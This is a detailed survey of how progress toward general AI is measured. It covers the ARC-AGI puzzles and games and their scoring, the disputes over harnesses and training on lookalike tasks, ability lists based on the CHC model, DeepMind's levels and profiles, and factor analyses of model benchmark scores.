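*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses one of the simpler tasks as an example. Each input is a 3×3 grid with one grey cell in every row. In the output, each row has a single colour, which depends on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Someone who notices this can solve a new grid in seconds. Remembering the answer does not help with other tasks, because each has its own rule.

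ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps. A grey-cell puzzle in this style might require the solver to colour the rows and then delete any row that matches the one above it. The solver has to work out the colours before knowing which rows to delete. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people need about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

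The foundation describes both versions as fully solvable by people, though not everyone solves every task. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks in version 1. The average test-taker scored 60% on version 2.

### Program search, test-time training and reasoning models

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program scored about 20% on the private tasks. Its developers had written a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or changing one colour to another. The program tried combinations of these until one turned every example input into the corresponding output, then applied that combination to the test grid.

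This method becomes impractical as rules get longer. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) mentions a later library of 160 operations from which researchers built all 400 training rules of version 1. With repeats allowed, there are about 4 million possible sequences of three operations and about 655 million of four. Much of the program's skill also came from the people who chose its operations, so under Chollet's definition, the program would get little credit for it.

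Larger language models didn't help much at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score in early 2024 was about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2020.

The next advance was *test-time training*, in which a system changes its parameters for each new task. It makes practice problems out of the task's examples, for instance by hiding the output of one pair and predicting it from the others. Rotating the grids or swapping colours gives many more problems. The system trains on these briefly, answers the task and discards the parameter changes. The best open-source entry in the 2024 competition used this method to score 53.5% on the private tasks. Test-time training is closer than program search to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the system learns from the task itself.

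*Reasoning models* work through many intermediate steps before answering, so they can check a guess against the examples and try another. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*. It used a great deal of computing power, and Vahdati and colleagues put the cost at $4,500 per task. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that everyone would have to update their intuitions about what AI can do.

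When version 2 came out three months later, reasoning systems scored in single digits and language models without a reasoning step scored 0%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The winner of that year's competition, which limited computing power, reached 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a commercial model not subject to that limit, reached 84.6% by February 2026, at a cost of $13.62 per task.

In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that methods of every kind did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in the methods' ability to combine rules. But in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so developers had found a way around any such limit.

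### Practice on lookalike tasks

A system can get around the test by training on so many similar tasks that few test tasks are really new to it. As the ARC Prize Foundation points out, a model can write and solve such tasks itself and then train on its successful reasoning.

A rough calculation shows why this could work on version 1, where most tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. If each step were one of the 160 operations, there would be 25,600 two-step rules, and a million generated tasks would cover each rule about 39 times on average. Real operations also have settings, such as which colour to change, so the true number of rules is larger. Still, a model with this much practice might only have to recognise rules that the test was designed to make it work out.

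The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 combined test-time training with synthetic tasks. Vahdati and colleagues report that the top teams needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples.

The evidence is less direct for frontier models. Language models receive ARC tasks as grids of digits, with each digit standing for a colour in a standard code. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Both are correct, but the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the code. The model must have learned the code in training.

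The foundation believes that frontier models' training covered the first two versions densely, by accident or on purpose. The colour code is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show that Google generated millions of tasks. The public tasks had been online for years, and ordinary web text could have taught the model the code. Beger and colleagues also cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on version 1's public training tasks, which were meant for training. None of this shows how much lower the models would have scored without training on ARC material.

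The foundation concluded that keeping the test tasks secret is not enough if they resemble the public ones. For version 3, it deliberately made the private tasks different from the public ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

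The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games, and used the program-length check to catch new games that were too similar to each other. A player who chooses moves at random should pass a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Introductory levels are allowed to be easier, and in the first level of one game the chance is 1 in 355.

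Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test models that run on their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used for competitions. The private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and overlap little with them, so practising on the public games or close copies should help less than it did in the first two versions.

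About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level on their first encounter with it. It revised or dropped the others.

This is the basis of the claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Individuals do much less well. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) completed the whole game. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

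### How the score works

Completing a level is not enough for a full score, because Chollet's definition rewards efficiency. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent takes, a, with a human baseline, h. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The current rule is:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels the agent doesn't complete score zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

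For example, an agent might play a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions for each. It completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and never finishes the fourth.

| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
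| Total | | | 15 | 1.6875 |

The agent completed three of the five levels but scores 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. A game score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The overall result is the average score across all games.

The maximum of 1.15 lets an agent make up for a slow level with fast ones. The foundation's paper gives the limit as 115% in its text, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms that a level can earn at most 1.15. If an agent completed the first four levels in 8 actions each, it could take up to 11 actions on the last and still score 100% under the current rule, or up to 16 under the paper's formula.

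ARC Prize changed the baseline soon after the launch. The original baseline was the second-best player on each level, and in at least one case a lucky early choice had determined how few moves a player needed to finish. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it.

*momom2's shortform* argues that the metric guarantees high scores for people and penalises anything below human efficiency, making it close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best players. The objection about human scores is fair, because the baseline for each level is the median of only the players who completed it. The claim that the metric is close to a yes-or-no test has held up less well, since models have scored at many points between 0% and 100%.

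A less obvious problem is that, to save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible because a level completed that slowly would be worth only 4%. But levels come in order, so an agent stopped on an early level also loses its chance at the later ones, which count for more.

### The dispute over harnesses

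At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any frontier model. Much smaller, specialised programs had done better in a preview competition the year before. The winner, a network that learned which actions changed the screen, scored 12.58%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the preview had only a few games.

A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools during a test. The foundation decided to use no special harness for its official leaderboard, to avoid two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific overfitting* means preparing a system with knowledge of the games it will be tested on. To show how easy this is, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing a system for this type of game, either by training it on similar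 games or by building strategies for ARC-AGI-3 into the harness, so that the score partly reflects the intelligence of the people who prepared it.

The foundation supported its decision with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among the original three, so the harness did help with one game its builders hadn't used.

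Scores rose quickly even without special harnesses. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol three months after GPT-5.5. Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July.

OpenAI thought its model's score of 7.8% was misleadingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back over at most about 42 screens.

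OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thoughts, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

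This argument is strong because neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so testing a model without that memory makes for a poor comparison with people. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, provided developers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. He also acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal if each uses its own settings.

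However, the 38.3% did not show that OpenAI's model was better than Opus 5, because OpenAI's figure was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, since the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. With the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

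### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives scores on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

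| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At high effort, Astra scored 45 points more with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Higher effort also made the tests cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score, which suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out.

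ARC Prize concludes that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline, using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must refer to the Provider Adapter, because an agent that did so well could not score only 62.7%. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The 55 games, which use only a few keys and coloured cells, cover a tiny part of that ability.

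ARC Prize says the two harnesses suit different evaluation questions. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would experience, and is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

We can't tell from either score how much the model had practised on similar games. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to 30.2% to better logical reasoning, but Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder compared this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model.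 Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Astra's scores are open to the same doubt because it also came out months after the format was public.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave these as the model's scores in late October 2026. In its testing policy, ARC Prize commits to releasing new versions about once a year, because sending tasks to companies' servers gradually exposes them. The policy doesn't name a successor to ARC-AGI-3.

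### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who understands the grey-cell puzzle can do more than fill in the next grid. They can also explain the rule, spot a mistake in somebody else's answer and make up a new example. Beger and colleagues tested five models on such abilities, using the 400 public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1. For each task, a model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
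- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- create a valid new pair
- repair a faulty pair without changing it too much
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The table compares the ordinary ARC score with the share of tasks on which a model passed all five parts.

| Model | Ordinary ARC score | All five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
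| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi had the lowest ordinary score of the five models but did about as well as Claude on the wider test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary score was similar to Claude's, and it passed all five parts on about 58% of tasks. Large differences between models therefore do not show up in the ordinary score.

Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five parts. With an independent 90% chance of passing each part, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from a real inability to reuse a rule, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks it had passed completely. Testing five different uses of a rule exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing the same use five times exposed one in 20.2%. The difference is real but small, so in these easier cases most failures seem to come from general unreliability rather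 than from using the rule in a new way.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another part, the answer agreed with the program 21.1% of the time. A low rate is expected, since a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program, but these cases do show that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

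On 50 new tasks that the team made by hand, each model passed all five parts between 1% and 8% of the time. Nobody measured how often people pass all five parts, though members of the team checked that others could solve the tasks in the ordinary way. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and all are older than Opus 5 and Astra.

### Keeping a skill

In all three versions of ARC-AGI, a system can forget a task as soon as it finishes it. Lenton and colleagues built a test in which tasks recur. Their main experiment presents 25 tasks from ARC-AGI-1 in a sequence of 200 problems, so each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid. To benefit from earlier problems, a system therefore has to store the rule rather than the answer.

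A system loses one point for each wrong answer and one for each example it asks to see, up to 16 points. If it fails the problem, it loses all 16. A system that solves a problem after one wrong answer and three examples loses 4 of its 16 points, or 25%. Chollet had suggested an interactive test of this kind in 2019.

After the sequence, the researchers freeze the system and give it two final tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar rules and one with 100 unfamiliar tasks. They measure how much less it spends than the same system starting from nothing. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model.

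| What the system keeps | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that it writes in an off-the-shelf harness | −1% | −1% |
| The examples it has already paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its parameters, trained on a stronger model's play | 57% | 29% |

The notes didn't help, even though the instructions said that tasks would return. Storing old examples worked better. Notes can help if a model records the right things. GLM-5.3 Flash, the stronger model, saved 74% on familiar rules when the researchers told it to write a program for each task, check it against the examples and reuse it, but programs for old rules were almost no use on new tasks.

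Only training the parameters made Qwen clearly more efficient on unfamiliar tasks. Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness, which had lowered its score at first. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar tasks with the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 with the harness. This was more than the 31 it had solved without the harness, so it had also learned something about solving ARC tasks.

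This training relied on imitating a stronger model, so it doesn't show that a system can improve this way on its own. Most of the experiments also used small models on the easiest version of ARC. A frontier model might know what to store without advice, but Lenton and colleagues leave that question for future work.

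## Lists of abilities and the search for a general factor

All three ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles or games on coloured grids, so a system could do well on them and still be unable to follow a spoken conversation or remember what a user said yesterday. Psychologists test people on a wider range of tasks, measuring memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities separately, and then study how the scores are related. AI researchers have borrowed both steps. Some list the abilities that a generally intelligent machine should have and test each one, while others look for a single factor that explains the scores of many models.

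### The g factor in people

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He explained this with a general factor, *g*, that influences performance on all of them.

*Factor analysis* is the statistical search for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. A closely related method, *principal component analysis*, is easier to show with numbers. Suppose many people take four tests, and any two of the tests have a correlation of 0.5. After putting the scores on a common scale, the method finds the weighted sum that varies most from person to person. Here all four tests get the same weight, and this sum, the first component, accounts for

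(1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%

of the total variation. Three smaller components account for 12.5% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, all four components would account for 25% each.

A large first component does not prove that people have one general ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, proposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250, which gives a correlation of 250/500, or 0.5. The first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance, even though no general ability exists in this model.

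The g factor also describes a group, not an individual. Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. If every machine in a group could do everything perfectly, their scores would not vary, and factor analysis would find no general factor.

Psychologists have since combined g with more specific abilities. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll* (CHC) model arranges them in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

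### Ten abilities with ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They base their list of abilities on the CHC model because decades of research support it and nearly all the major individual intelligence tests follow it. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and leaves out physical abilities and senses such as touch and smell.

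| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
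| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts about a campaign Napoleon never fought | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly multiply three small numbers | 3 | 3 |
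| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero because it had no appreciable ability to keep new information from one session to the next. Users could partly get around this by putting everything relevant into the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues expected that to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A search engine can make up for unreliable recall of facts, but it doesn't give a system memories of its own experience. These scores date from 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

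The total depends on how the list divides abilities. The 16-ability version of CHC treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. If they had averaged the two scores into one and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

Their definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular questions, but also means two graders could score the same system differently.

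### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. One alternative is the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% regardless of its other scores.

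Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 16% for GPT-5. That figure depends heavily on the value chosen. With a hundredth instead, GPT-5 would score about 39%.

Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of means, from the ordinary average to one that penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. It is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, than the ordinary average is. This is weak support for the score, because a share of puzzles solved and a mean of ten abilities measure different things.

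The geometric mean draws attention to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points, its average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to over 50%. Whether that jump is reasonable depends on the work the system is meant to do. A translator may not need to remember yesterday's text, but a project manager who forgets every meeting can't do the job. No formula for combining the scores will be right for both jobs, so reporting all ten scores is more useful, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend.

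### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

A single total also doesn't specify how much ability is enough. Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

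Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue counts as Exceptional Narrow AI. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI.

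A system's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, since a high percentile would be much easier to reach if the group included everyone in the world. Percentiles also depend on test conditions. KataGo's rank among Go players, for example, depends on whether its opponents know how to exploit its weakness.

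Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. The fourth requires success in most domains of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the five levels address a weakness in Levels of AGI, which classifies systems only as narrow or general. A system that could do a third of human tasks would count as narrow, as would a system that could do only one.

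In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. An evaluator would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each.

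| | Levels of AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | 2026 cognitive framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system must do | Most cognitive tasks, with no fixed list | Tasks for ten abilities | Tasks for ten faculties |
| People used for comparison | Adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Result | One level | Ten scores and a total | A profile of ten percentiles |
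| Systems rated | Chatbots of 2023, approximately | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None, only hypothetical examples |

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. But far fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, about 1 in 11 would. A machine that fell below the median on one faculty would therefore resemble most people, who also fall below it on at least one.

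Both lists of ten abilities may also include more than general intelligence requires. A blind adult would lose all 10 points that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to visual processing, but that wouldn't show that the person lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently.

Access to tools is another difficulty. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, including their tools, because developers don't always disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. They want people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

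Researchers can't yet apply the framework fully, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public Kaggle contest to build evaluations for the framework. The new tests will need evidence of construct validity, since a task that isolates attention in people may not do so in a machine.

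### A general factor among AI models

Researchers can look for abilities in models' existing benchmark scores instead of choosing the abilities in advance. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compared the components in real scores with those in random data of the same shape. A component counts as meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce.

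Epoch AI found one large component, which it calls general capability. A second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise. Among models of similar general capability, those that scored high on the second component seemed better at tasks that require a series of actions but worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named this component after Anthropic's Claude models.

In another comparison, Epoch AI reported a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If ten benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.68, the first principal component would account for about 71% of the variation. Epoch AI cites these correlations as its reason for combining benchmarks into a single index, which makes models easier to compare.

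But models can have a strong general factor just because newer ones are better at everything. Six invented models show how:

| Model | Year | Coding score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 2024 | 55 | 45 |
| E | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at vision, but across all six models the correlation between the two scores is 0.89. Epoch AI warns about this effect, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

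Between 2023 and 2025, the developers in this example could have added computing power, coding data and images to their training, and each addition might have improved one ability without affecting the others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that many model capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in pretraining. A large first component could therefore reflect a general ability that grows with computing power, or it could arise because developers with more computing power also train on more of everything.

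Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing models of the same age and size, or by adding one kind of training and observing which scores rise. Xi and colleagues took the second approach in experiments with agents, and most of the gain was in the environment used for training. This shows that a correlation across models can't predict what will happen when a developer trains for one benchmark. It doesn't rule out a general ability, since practice has fairly narrow benefits in people too.

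The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. One analysis of language models found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found only one. Krakauer analyses 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and allows the pattern of correlations to change from one period to another.

Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on long-term memory, those scores don't vary, so they can't contribute to any factor. An analysis of benchmark scores would then find a general factor but miss the weakness, which a list of abilities would show.

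### How much a system can do, and how evenly

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up measuring intelligence and measure breadth and reliability across tasks instead. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- *Generality* means that a system should do well on many tasks.
- *Stability* means that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
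- *Realism* means that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence.

They argue that only the first is necessary. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can measure its performance at all three without assuming it has general athletic ability.

Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by comparing models' results on ARC-AGI with their ratings from LMArena users. They find that models that score higher on one often don't score higher on the other. This seems to conflict with the high correlations Epoch AI reports. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, because a group of similar models will usually show weaker correlations than a group that spans several years.

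Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then argue that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only at the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails at some trivial ones. To distinguish such systems, they draw on 2021 work by José Hernández-Orallo and others that separates how much a system can do from how evenly it succeeds.

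The 2021 method starts with a graph of a system's success rate at each level of difficulty. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the graph. H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, if there are equally many tasks at each level. Then:

spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

If a system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5. The spread is therefore zero and the generality has no upper limit. Two invented office assistants show what happens in less extreme cases:

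| Difficulty | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 2–4 | 100% | 50% |
| 4–6 | 50% | 50% |
| 6–8 | 0% | 50% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Average difficulty of solved tasks | 2.6 | 5 |
| Spread | 1 | 5 |
| Generality | 1 | 0.2 |

Assistant A can do any easy task. Assistant B might be a specialist that can do every invoice task, however difficult, but no calendar tasks. A customer who gave each assistant only easy tasks would find A completely reliable and B wrong half the time, but their average scores would be equal and would not show this difference. Under this method, a system can also be very general but not very capable, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of simple tasks and nothing else.

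Unlike g, this measure applies to a single system and doesn't change when evaluators add other systems to the comparison. It also doesn't depend on how they group tasks into subjects, but it depends heavily on how they measure difficulty. If difficulty means difficulty for people, a model that solves advanced mathematics but fails simple puzzles has low generality. If it means the share of AI systems that fail, the same model may look highly general.

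Dhar and colleagues print a different formula for spread, based on how far the difficulties of the solved tasks lie from their average. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above it, while another does the same up to difficulty 8. Both are perfectly general under the original formula, but Dhar and colleagues' formula oddly gives the more capable system a larger spread and therefore lower generality.

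They also offer a theorem that supports testing on many tasks. With n tasks instead of one, the maximum gap between the measured and true results shrinks by a factor of about √n, so 16 tasks would make it about a quarter as large. This applies to new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

Researchers can rate each task on several *demand scales*, one for each ability, to show when a task is hard in one way and easy in every other, which a single scale of difficulty can't do. For example, summarising a legal contract might require level 4 reading and level 1 arithmetic. If an assistant usually succeeds at reading tasks only up to level 3, an evaluator can predict that it will probably fail at this one. Comparing such predictions with results on new tasks gives better evidence that the scales are valid than a long list of abilities does.

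### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs. According to Morris and colleagues, they argued this because the models could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of task in several languages and learn from a few examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but reply that a system must also perform well. For example, a model might attempt every mathematics problem but often get the answer wrong.

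An essay in *Nature* by Chen and others (2026) renewed the claim that general intelligence has arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, says the essay counts success in the Turing test as evidence. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that good results, even on many benchmarks, do not establish general intelligence. Some programs have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting inexpert judges, and developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. They also think that defining AGI by benchmark scores or economic value abandons the term's original meaning of flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

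Their second argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded on new photographs, but nobody concluded that they reasoned as people do. In a study of judgments about news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold a firm judgment, while the models tended to give a confident one.

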